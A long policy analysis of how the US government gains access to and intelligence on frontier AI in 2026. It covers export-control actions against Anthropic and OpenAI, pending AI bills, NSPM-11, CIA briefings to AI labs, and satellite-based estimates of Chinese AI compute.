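OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in place, it released the model only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked it to start with a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work with officials towards general availability. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

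It isn't clear how much say officials had in choosing the partners. OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had told the government who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the federal government, and PYMNTS describes them as approved by the administration. These descriptions imply different degrees of control, and OpenAI's is the least specific, although it is the only one of the three with direct knowledge.

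### Is the framework still voluntary?

The order's text supports the administration's claim that participation is voluntary. Its key provisions use the word "voluntary", it expressly disclaims licensing, and it invokes no statute that would let officials punish a company for staying out. The White House has presented the order as working "hand-in-hand with American industry" instead of regulating from the top down. Trump had postponed the May version because it might get in the way of America's lead over China, a concern that is hard to reconcile with a plan to introduce licensing secretly.

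Critics reply that the order's text no longer describes what happens. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the same argument and stresses that Congress never authorised such a system. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that approval had become "opaque, almost vibes-based".

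On the libertarian side, Adam Thierer complained in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were in court over the designation. Just Security also notes that nobody has explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models. It is reasonable to suspect that the administration was targeting Anthropic, but OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the administration, also had to limit its launch two weeks later.

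According to Just Security's analysis of the order, the president could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system without a statute, and courts would quickly block an attempt. The administration hasn't openly attempted one, so the order contains nothing for a company to challenge. The June letter, by contrast, is a binding command that probably does rest on a statute. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution. Such a case could take months, while Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks by cooperating.

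Open-weight models raise their own constitutional questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights count as speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

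The companies have not defended a right to release whatever they like. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company would press for mandatory evaluations, because no lab should make such decisions alone. Just Security's analysis offers another explanation, which is that large companies with good access to the White House may gain from rules that they help to write and that smaller rivals can't see.

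Critics cite Commerce's action against Anthropic in June, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the administration reportedly didn't finish the framework until early August. The action shows that officials will coerce a company outside the framework, but not what happens to a company that declines to join it. No case of a company declining is public, and neither are the framework's rules. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

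Still, the framework doesn't seem voluntary in the ordinary sense. A developer deciding whether to take part knows that Commerce can switch off its newest product without giving reasons. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The threat would exist under any president who kept this power, whatever the current one's motives.

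Frazier and Rozenshtein anticipated some of this in May. They considered the draft order about as mild as a government response could be, and warned that without a settled process the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared. Commerce sent its letter less than three weeks later, when the administration had signed the order but not yet built the process it called for.

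### What Congress might compel

Three bills now before Congress or in draft would replace this ad hoc approach with legal duties. According to Hashim and colleagues, who compare the bills as they stood on 4 December 2026, all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

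| Bill | Who would examine models | Main duties and powers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal or external use; binding safety standards; possible limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

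The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most information. Under it, evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which neither CAISI's voluntary agreements nor Executive Order 14409 guarantees. CAISI could also require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. To enforce those limits, it would have to know a company's compute and research plans in some detail. The bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately.

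Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In effect, it would give congressional authorisation to the administration's present practice. In September he had argued for truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The choice between independent monitors and government staff affects what intelligence agencies could learn. A government evaluator with a clearance could compare a company's internal model with classified reports on a Chinese one, while a private auditor usually could not and might pass on only a verdict.

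The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill led by a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version, which would have based developers' duties on their size. Those duties included independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The bill would also have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

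Other proposals would give the government more control over AI than knowledge of it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models.

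None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then will expire. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help bills sponsored mostly by Democrats, but Trump could veto them.

### What Beijing can demand

Chinese law gives officials much broader powers, at least on paper. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Other articles let intelligence officers request help and, with approval, enter restricted premises and examine files. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days or, in serious cases, prosecuted.

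Lawyers disagree about how far Chinese law can compel companies to give access. The law firm Zhong Lun argued on behalf of Huawei in 2018 that Chinese law did not oblige the company to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that the law's wording matters less than whether a company could realistically refuse, since it would have little hope of winning in a Chinese court. Clarke's argument seems stronger for AI developers too. But it concerns what officials could do, and there is hardly any public evidence of intelligence agencies using the law to obtain a developer's models. Outsiders probably wouldn't hear of it if they had, because of the duty of secrecy.

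China's rules on generative AI are much better documented. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. If inspectors ask, it must explain the sources, scale and labelling of its training data and how its algorithm works. Companies do comply, as the agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

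The filings mostly cover what a model may say. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, many about political content, and show that the model answers acceptably at least 90% of the time. An official would learn little from these results about whether the model can break into a network. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a Chinese developer's internal model may escape routine inspection, as an American developer's does.

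State shareholdings give officials another way to get access. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. Local government funds have also invested in Zhipu. A director can read board papers and object to plans, but the public record shows only the appointment, not what the director asked for. State investors do not necessarily pass technical secrets to Beijing, and many of them are city governments hoping for jobs and a return.

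The evidence of intervention is firmer this year. It includes the summer talks between China's Commerce Ministry and developers, the ministry's new register of technology transfers, and the travel curbs on AI staff. Beijing probably knows more about its developers than these episodes show, but the United States took the most drastic action on public record against a frontier developer in 2026.

### From domestic access to foreign developers

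With complete access to American companies, evaluators working under the SAFE AI Act could establish exactly how long those companies hold back finished models, but not how long Chinese developers do. The lag between American and Chinese developers' internal models would therefore remain uncertain by several months.

Domestic access is more useful for learning what AI can do than for learning what other countries have built. Officials who have examined an unreleased American model know what is already possible and can prepare for a foreign model with the same capabilities. But they can't tell from the American model whether anyone in China has built an equivalent.

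The powers most likely to help a government learn about foreign AI developers are those that reach foreigners' own transactions and messages. Export licences show some of the chips a Chinese company has bought, a cloud rule would show some of the computing it rents, and section 702 may show what a few of its staff have written. All three depend on the developer using American goods or services, and China is trying to reduce that dependence. A developer that trained a model on Huawei's chips and discussed it only on Chinese networks could finish it without creating any record that the US government could order an American company to produce.

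## How do intelligence and defence needs shape what is shared, and with whom?

When a Chinese developer leaves no records with American companies, the US government has to rely on its intelligence agencies. They can watch only a limited number of things closely, so the president sets their priorities. The two most recent public instructions on AI are President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 to replace it.

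| | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence priority | Foreign threats to American AI and chip companies | Foreign AI itself, from chips to government policy |
| Tests of American models | Commerce's AI Safety Institute leads; the NSA and the Energy Department run classified tests | Defence and intelligence agencies write the methods for national security tests |
| Help for companies | Protection from foreign spies | Security partnerships, including against distillation |
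| Allies | A study of joint development and use of AI | A plan to share findings about foreign AI |

Biden was mainly worried about theft. In a memorandum, he gave officials 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities to better cover foreign attempts to get at American AI through research collaborations, investments, insiders and hacking. Agencies would have learned something about foreign developers along the way, because what foreign spies try to steal shows what their own side lacks. The memorandum also had a classified annex on adversaries' use of AI, so the secret instructions may have gone further than the public ones.

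Trump told the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees 18 agencies, to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies. The White House defines these broadly, to include cloud services and data labelling as well as chips and models. The instruction also covers how foreigners use AI, and any foreign AI policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. It doesn't mention China and, read literally, would cover a European AI law that hurt American companies. That is in tension with the next sentence, in which Trump asks the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies.

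Two former officials reached different conclusions about the change in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that Trump has moved testing from a civilian standards body into the security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Secretary, whose department tests models through CAISI. But CAISI had signed three new testing agreements a month earlier and kept publishing assessments all summer, so the civilian channel has survived alongside the military one.

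NSPM-11 also gave the agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. Through these partnerships, the NSA's AI Security Center and other bodies may exchange threat intelligence with developers, attack their models in joint exercises, help vet their staff and help secure their data centres. This is consulted access, but companies that show the government their weak points get classified warnings in return, which is more than CAISI can offer on its own.

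### Using a model and learning from it

Intelligence and defence agencies want American frontier models partly as tools for jobs such as translation, analysis and finding software flaws. They also want to know what an adversary could do with an equally capable model.

Suppose CAISI's public tests showed a new Chinese model performing as well as an American one from six months ago. The NSA could test how far the American model got, without its safeguards, against a replica of a military network. The result would be a reasonable first guess at what the Chinese model could do there. If the Chinese model's weights are public, the NSA can check the guess, perhaps with the classified benchmark that Trump ordered in June. If the model is closed, the agency may have only this guess, which could be poor because two models with the same overall score can differ a lot in hacking ability.

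Agencies need a good relationship with a developer both to use its models and to judge an adversary, but the two purposes call for different terms. Agencies that want to use a model want it on the day of release. Government Executive (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that the security agencies are adopting AI too slowly, and Trump ordered them to close the gap between the models that the public can use and those available to national security staff, which may be outdated. Testers want several weeks with a model before its release, and they have reason to ask for more time if a result is worrying.

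Usage limits matter much more to military users than to testers. A tester needs a model without safeguards, but only for a small team in a sealed laboratory, and can promise not to use it for anything else. A military user needs permission for thousands of people to use the model, including for tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Still, a contract that bans weapons work without an exception for tests could stop a tester from asking whether the model helps to design weapons. Biden's instructions on chemical and biological tests addressed a related problem, asking for precautions so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

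Secrecy is harder still. Government users and testers don't want a company to read their questions, which could reveal an operation or a gap in the government's knowledge, but testers have to tell the company enough to fix the problems they find. An agency that also conducts cyber operations may prefer not to report a flaw in an American model, because a Chinese model may have the same flaw, which the agency could exploit. The US government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would require the NSA to examine whether that process works for AI.

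Biden partly separated testing AI models for dangers from deciding whether to use them. He asked the AI Safety Institute to do the testing and left each agency to decide whether a model suited its own work. One advantage was that a developer could help the testers without agreeing to anything about military use.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models. Anthropic's contract barred their use in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the department designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, as Nguyen recounts.

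The Pentagon argues that the law already restricts what it may do, and that elected leaders and their commanders, not a supplier, should decide on military operations. It also says commanders can't safely plan around software if its maker might object to a new use halfway through an operation, or switch the software off.

Anthropic argues that current models make too many mistakes to choose targets without a human, and that surveillance law doesn't yet account for what AI can do. An agency can lawfully buy a lot of scattered data about Americans, and a capable model could combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. In practice, "all lawful purposes" also means whatever the government's lawyers consider lawful until a court disagrees. Nguyen thinks the dispute left this question open and that Congress should settle it.

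The Pentagon seems right that a vendor shouldn't be able to disable a system that soldiers already depend on. It had a weaker case for punishing a company that stated its limits in advance, because it could have bought from somebody else, as it then did. A supply-chain risk designation goes much further than switching vendors, and Congress wrote the power to address a different danger: that an enemy might sabotage military equipment through a supplier.

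In NSPM-11, Trump sided with the Pentagon on control. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the agencies rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Horowitz asks how the country gains from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

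The memorandum answers a small part of Horowitz's question by letting an agency head grant a waiver of up to a year to keep working with an excluded company. Its examples include testing and exchanging threat intelligence, so the drafters evidently realised that the government might want to learn from a company it refused to buy from.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon didn't stop it from sharing information with the rest of the government. CAISI renegotiated its testing agreement with the company in the spring, and in September the agencies' advisory on distillation repeated Anthropic's evidence about MiniMax. But Anthropic was volunteering this information while it was in court against another department, and its lawyers may well have questioned whether it should share all of it.

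### What the CIA tells American developers

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that information also flows from government to companies, through a new CIA unit that gives leading American AI developers some top-secret intelligence and analysis about Chinese AI to help them stay ahead. According to *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026), the briefings cover China's AI strategy, where its work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its spies are trying to get.

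Three unnamed US officials, one current and two former, confirmed the programme to the Post, but its details are less well supported. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026) attributes the claim that a special unit exists to a single former official. A current and a former official said that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but the Post couldn't confirm which of them take part or how detailed the material is. The companies, the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence's office declined to comment or didn't reply. The current official said that Congress had been notified.

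The next day, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026* (2026), Mao said that China was "gravely concerned". She accused American intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security matter and of having "stolen trade secrets from other countries", but gave no example. American officials have made a very similar accusation against China for years. The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026) reports that concern about Chinese spying on American technology motivated the new programme.

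The CIA might learn as much from the briefings as the companies do. An officer who obtains a few pages of a Chinese developer's plans may not be able to tell a breakthrough from a routine experiment, but an engineer who has trained frontier models probably can. The CIA would learn even from the engineer's questions. But if one company reports a distillation campaign, another could hear about it in a CIA briefing, with the source removed, and mistake it for independent evidence.

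The material would also be in buildings that Chinese intelligence already targets. American agencies often disguise their sources when they warn companies about hackers. They would have to do the same here, and the more detail they removed, the less an engineer could say about the rest.

### Do the briefings break the rules on commercial espionage?

For decades the CIA avoided stealing foreign companies' secrets to benefit American ones. According to TechSpot, presidents and agency heads thought that spies should protect the country, not particular businesses, and feared that giving stolen secrets to a few chosen companies would distort the domestic market.

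President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance bars US agencies from collecting foreign companies' private commercial information or trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allows them to collect the same information to protect national security. President Obama had put the ban in writing in 2014, after failing to persuade China to stop its own industrial espionage. The CIA declined to explain how the briefings fit with Biden's order.

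The limits leave agencies considerable discretion. Both presidents were regulating signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, so the text doesn't clearly cover a document that a human source hands to a CIA officer. It also restricts why an agency collects information more clearly than how the agency uses it later. If the CIA intercepted a developer's plans in order to warn the president and only later thought of telling OpenAI, a government lawyer could argue that nobody had broken the rule.

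Much therefore depends on what is in the briefings:

| What a briefing might contain | Does it fit the limits? |
|---|---|
| American technologies that Chinese spies are after | Yes; this is ordinary counterintelligence |
| Beijing's AI strategy | Almost certainly, since the secrets belong to a state and not to a company |
| Problems that a particular Chinese developer can't solve | Perhaps, depending on how and why the CIA collected the information |
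| A Chinese developer's training methods | Only on a very generous reading |

The reported topics correspond mainly to the first three rows. Nothing public suggests that the CIA has handed over training methods. Still, information about a rival's failures is commercially valuable. A company that learned a Chinese developer had wasted six months on some technique could avoid the same mistake.

The administration's best defence is that leadership in AI is a matter of national security, so any help to the companies' sales is incidental. NSPM-11 supports this by listing "strategic competitiveness" alongside national security as a reason to collect intelligence. But the same argument would apply to chips, batteries, medicines or any other industry that a president called strategic. If it is accepted, the limits on using intelligence to help companies will formally remain but forbid very little.

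Supporters of the briefings can point to the Cold War, when the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. The comparison fits a company building a model for the Pentagon better than one selling subscriptions, because the contractors worked for the US government and had no Soviet competitor for civilian customers. American AI companies compete with Alibaba and DeepSeek worldwide, and often with each other, so a briefing for five of them could leave a sixth at a disadvantage.

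From what is known, the briefings probably comply with the wording of the limits, but their reported aim of keeping American companies ahead is close to what Obama and Biden meant to prohibit. A president could clarify the limits by amending the 2022 order to specify what the CIA may share.

### What the Senate's bill would change

Congress may write its own rules. In May the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 to approve an annual intelligence bill, S. 4615, which includes a title on AI. The bill was on the full Senate's calendar when the committee published its explanatory report on 5 August. Congress has often passed such bills as part of the annual defence act, and provisions can change or be dropped before passage, so what follows is the committee's version.

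Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a three-year pilot scheme at the NSA's AI Security Center. The NSA would give AI companies intelligence about foreign attempts to exploit American AI systems, including distillation, theft and sabotage. It would write versions that reveal less about its sources so that it could share them. The companies could talk to each other as well as to the NSA, which might help them identify a distillation campaign that each sees only in part.

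The drafters tried to avoid some of the problems that the CIA's briefings raise. A company could use the intelligence "solely" to detect, prevent or reduce malicious foreign activity, not to improve its products, and couldn't pass it on without permission. The NSA couldn't favour one company over another when choosing participants. Under these terms, a warning about Chinese hackers would clearly qualify, but an assessment of where Chinese research was struggling would not. But the section wouldn't stop the CIA from providing such an assessment, because it governs only the NSA's scheme.

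The scheme's eligibility rule is a weak point, because it admits only those who already supply AI or its infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. The bill bars the NSA from excluding a company for its political views, but a company that declined all military and intelligence work on principle would still be excluded because it had no contract. A company that lost its contracts in a dispute like Anthropic's could also stop receiving warnings, although Chinese developers would presumably keep trying to copy its models.

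Section 704 would require the same NSA centre to run a subsidised test-bed, a secure set of computers where university and company researchers could study AI security. They could test a developer's unreleased models there with its consent. The NSA could restrict what the researchers publish only as far as necessary to protect classified information or the developer's secrets. That is unusually generous for an intelligence agency, but a developer would probably regard most interesting facts about an unreleased model as secrets. The bill also directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has been revoked, so this provision will have to be corrected before the test-bed opens.

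According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced chips, chip-making equipment or American model weights. The director would report on the buyer's dealings with China, the likely military and surveillance uses, and what would happen if the technology were passed on. The same requirement would apply before the United States made an agreement on AI with another government.

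This could teach the US government a lot about AI projects in countries that buy American chips, since the agencies would have to explain in each report how they intended to check that the buyer kept to its licence. The process could also be very slow. The committee mentions no exception for small or repeat orders, and a friendly government that waited three months for chips, knowing that US intelligence agencies were writing a report on it, might well look for another supplier.

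The committee also directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to set up "bidirectional information exchanges" with AI companies and researchers. The government would brief them on threats and, in return, ask them to volunteer what they knew about foreign misuse of their models, break-ins, distillation and sabotage. The committee had heard repeatedly that the government wasn't talking enough to leading AI companies about these risks. It recommends faster security clearances, or one-time permission to see a particular secret, for leading people in the field.

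This direction is in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, not the bill, so it doesn't have the force of law, although agencies rarely ignore the committee that authorises their budgets. It usefully goes further than section 701 by including academic and nonprofit researchers who sell nothing to the government. But it would add another channel alongside the NSA's pilot, the partnerships under NSPM-11 and the CIA's briefings. Trump asked agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable". Without coordination, a company could answer the same question four times, or tell one agency something the others never heard.

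### What secrecy costs

A classified finding about a Chinese model can help only the few people who are allowed to read it. CAISI's published assessments also reach organisations without that access, such as a hospital deciding whether to install the model or a foreign ministry that has no intelligence agreement with Washington.

Publication also exposes mistakes, such as the distillation advisory's claim that DeepSeek used GPT-5 to train R1, which was released before GPT-5. A secret briefing might contain a similar error, but the companies receiving it could not ask outsiders for help and would have little reason to risk annoying the people who invited them by pointing it out. Outsiders also cannot check the NSA's classified benchmark or CAISI's unpublished tests.

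Secrecy also limits oversight. Two of the three senators who voted against the intelligence bill, Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, complained that the committee had prevented necessary debate on certain classified activities. They couldn't say publicly what the activities were, so voters can't tell whether any concerned AI.

The committee's Section 604 would make some outside advice harder to get. It would bar a central intelligence budget from supporting joint analysis with nonprofit groups that take money from foreign governments outside the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The rule would reduce the risk of foreign influence, but it could also exclude a research group that understands Chinese AI better than the agencies do, if that group has a grant from Germany or Japan.

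The think tank SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* proposes regular comparisons of American and foreign technology that draw on companies at home and in allied countries. Officials would present the results to Congress and the public every year. The public report couldn't include the most valuable secrets, but agencies would have to state their conclusions publicly, so experts could challenge them and allies could quote them.

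Trump wants to share findings with allies only "as appropriate", and agencies usually protect a source by passing on a conclusion without the evidence for it. A British official who hears from American agencies that a Chinese developer is hiding a dangerous model can ask UK AISI to test the developer's released models, but those tests can't confirm that an unreleased one exists. The ally has to either trust the American agencies or ignore them. It may be more inclined to ignore them if it knows that the same intelligence helps American companies that compete with its own.

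Foreign governments may also come to see American AI companies as part of the American state. Washington has long made the same argument about Chinese companies, which must by law assist China's intelligence services. Beijing can now point to the CIA's briefings and to the offer in NSPM-11 to help vet companies' staff. The Senate bill would add a fellowship that sends intelligence employees to technology companies and then back to their agencies. Each of these has a sensible purpose, but an official in Beijing or Paris could reasonably wonder what else the companies do for the agencies.

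Suspicion of spying could make foreign AI harder to study. A Chinese developer that thinks any American account could belong to the CIA might restrict its online service or stop answering researchers' emails. Chinese engineers might avoid former classmates who work at OpenAI. American officials would then have to rely more on secret sources, which would deepen the suspicion.

For now, American companies can answer the charge that they are arms of the state. They can decline a briefing, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and then fought it in court. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. But the Pentagon's response and the contract rules in NSPM-11 have given the next company much more to lose by refusing.

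## What can intelligence collection reveal about AI projects that are not announced?

Intelligence agencies don't publish how they follow foreign AI projects. The fullest public guides are papers on how states could check each other's compliance with a future treaty limiting AI. Some of the methods they describe, such as inspections, would need the other side's consent, but an agency could use many of the rest today on an unannounced project.

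*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates dozens of these methods. It gives satellite images, human sources and financial intelligence its highest rating for feasibility, and estimates that each would be ready in under a year. Agencies have used all three for decades, which helps explain the ratings. The ratings show how soon a state could apply a method to AI, but not how much the method would reveal.

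### Buildings, heat and electricity

A satellite can photograph a data centre without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China, the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

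*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site that large usually needs cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look out of place on a fairly small building. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to resemble what hospitals and hotels use. Intelligence agencies may well do better than this threshold, which comes from a single test. In that test, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones.

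The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with computing power equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Spreading work over many small sites also makes detection harder. Both researchers belong to a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI and would presumably like a treaty to be enforceable, which makes their doubts more persuasive.

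Infrared images help show whether a site is running. Servers work day and night, so a busy data centre stays at a fairly constant temperature. The heat doesn't show what the servers are computing, although very dense cooling is a good hint that the chips are for AI. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but a country can bar them from its airspace.

Electricity records would show an unannounced AI data center as a large load that barely changes overnight. Other businesses, including cryptocurrency mines, have similar loads, and US officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Governments also rarely have access to another country's utility bills, but they can look for power lines in satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,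 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that burying the lines would take a long time and leave visible construction work.

### From a building to a training run

Analysts can estimate a site's computing power from images of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans, then estimates how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power is available to the computers. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It has also made larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling for another and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic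 for a building of that size.

Suppose that an analyst has estimated a site's computing equipment at 100 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the servers and networking, uses 1.4 kilowatts, then:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 71,000 chips

Suppose also that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that a training run achieves 40% of this in practice, and that it lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

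71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 16 times the earlier estimate for pre-training MiniMax's M4. But the type of chip can change the answer considerably. Analysts compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, by Epoch AI's figures, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis gets about 1,180. The example above assumes 714.

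| Assumptions for the same 100-megawatt site | Operations |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips as efficient as those at Horinger | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Half the chips answer customers' questions | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| The run lasts 30 days | 7.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Horinger's chips, half of them training, for 30 days | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 15, even without any error in the power estimate. China's draft export rules and President Biden's revoked reporting rule both set a threshold at 10²⁶ operations, well inside this range. An official with only a satellite image therefore couldn't tell whether the site had trained a model above the threshold.

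Even a perfect estimate of compute wouldn't show whether the developer had trained one large model or sixteen like M4, or how good the models were. A developer with better methods or data can train a better model with the same compute, and a failed training run uses as much electricity as a successful one.

### How many data centres can outsiders see in China?

In early December 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. It estimated that they held 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Open-source coverage has improved quickly. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), captured only 10–20% of the global total in March 2025.

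Coverage of China is much poorer. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, says that only three of the 86 sites then covered were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because some announced sites may never open and many sites are probably too small to interest Epoch AI. Still, outsiders have clearly examined only a small part of what China has built.

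Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much work it takes to assess one of these sites. Analysts followed the site through images from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. They judged the first building operational in June 2025, partly because moving fan blades had left coloured streaks in the image. Another building had a crane over it in March 2026 and cars parked outside in May. By August, the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. The chip types, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, are also estimates.

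In early November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. A month later, Colossus 2 had grown to almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the figure had fallen to about 5.5%. Horinger has nearly 14% of Colossus 2's power, so comparing the two by power alone would overstate the Chinese site's relative capacity by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that another Chinese site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had about 66,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

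These comparisons are good evidence that China's known sites are much smaller than the largest American ones. They are weaker evidence of how much computing capacity Chinese developers have, because developers can rent it at several sites or abroad. Satellite images don't show who is using a data centre, and contracts between developers and data-centre owners are often secret, even in the United States.

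### Following the chips

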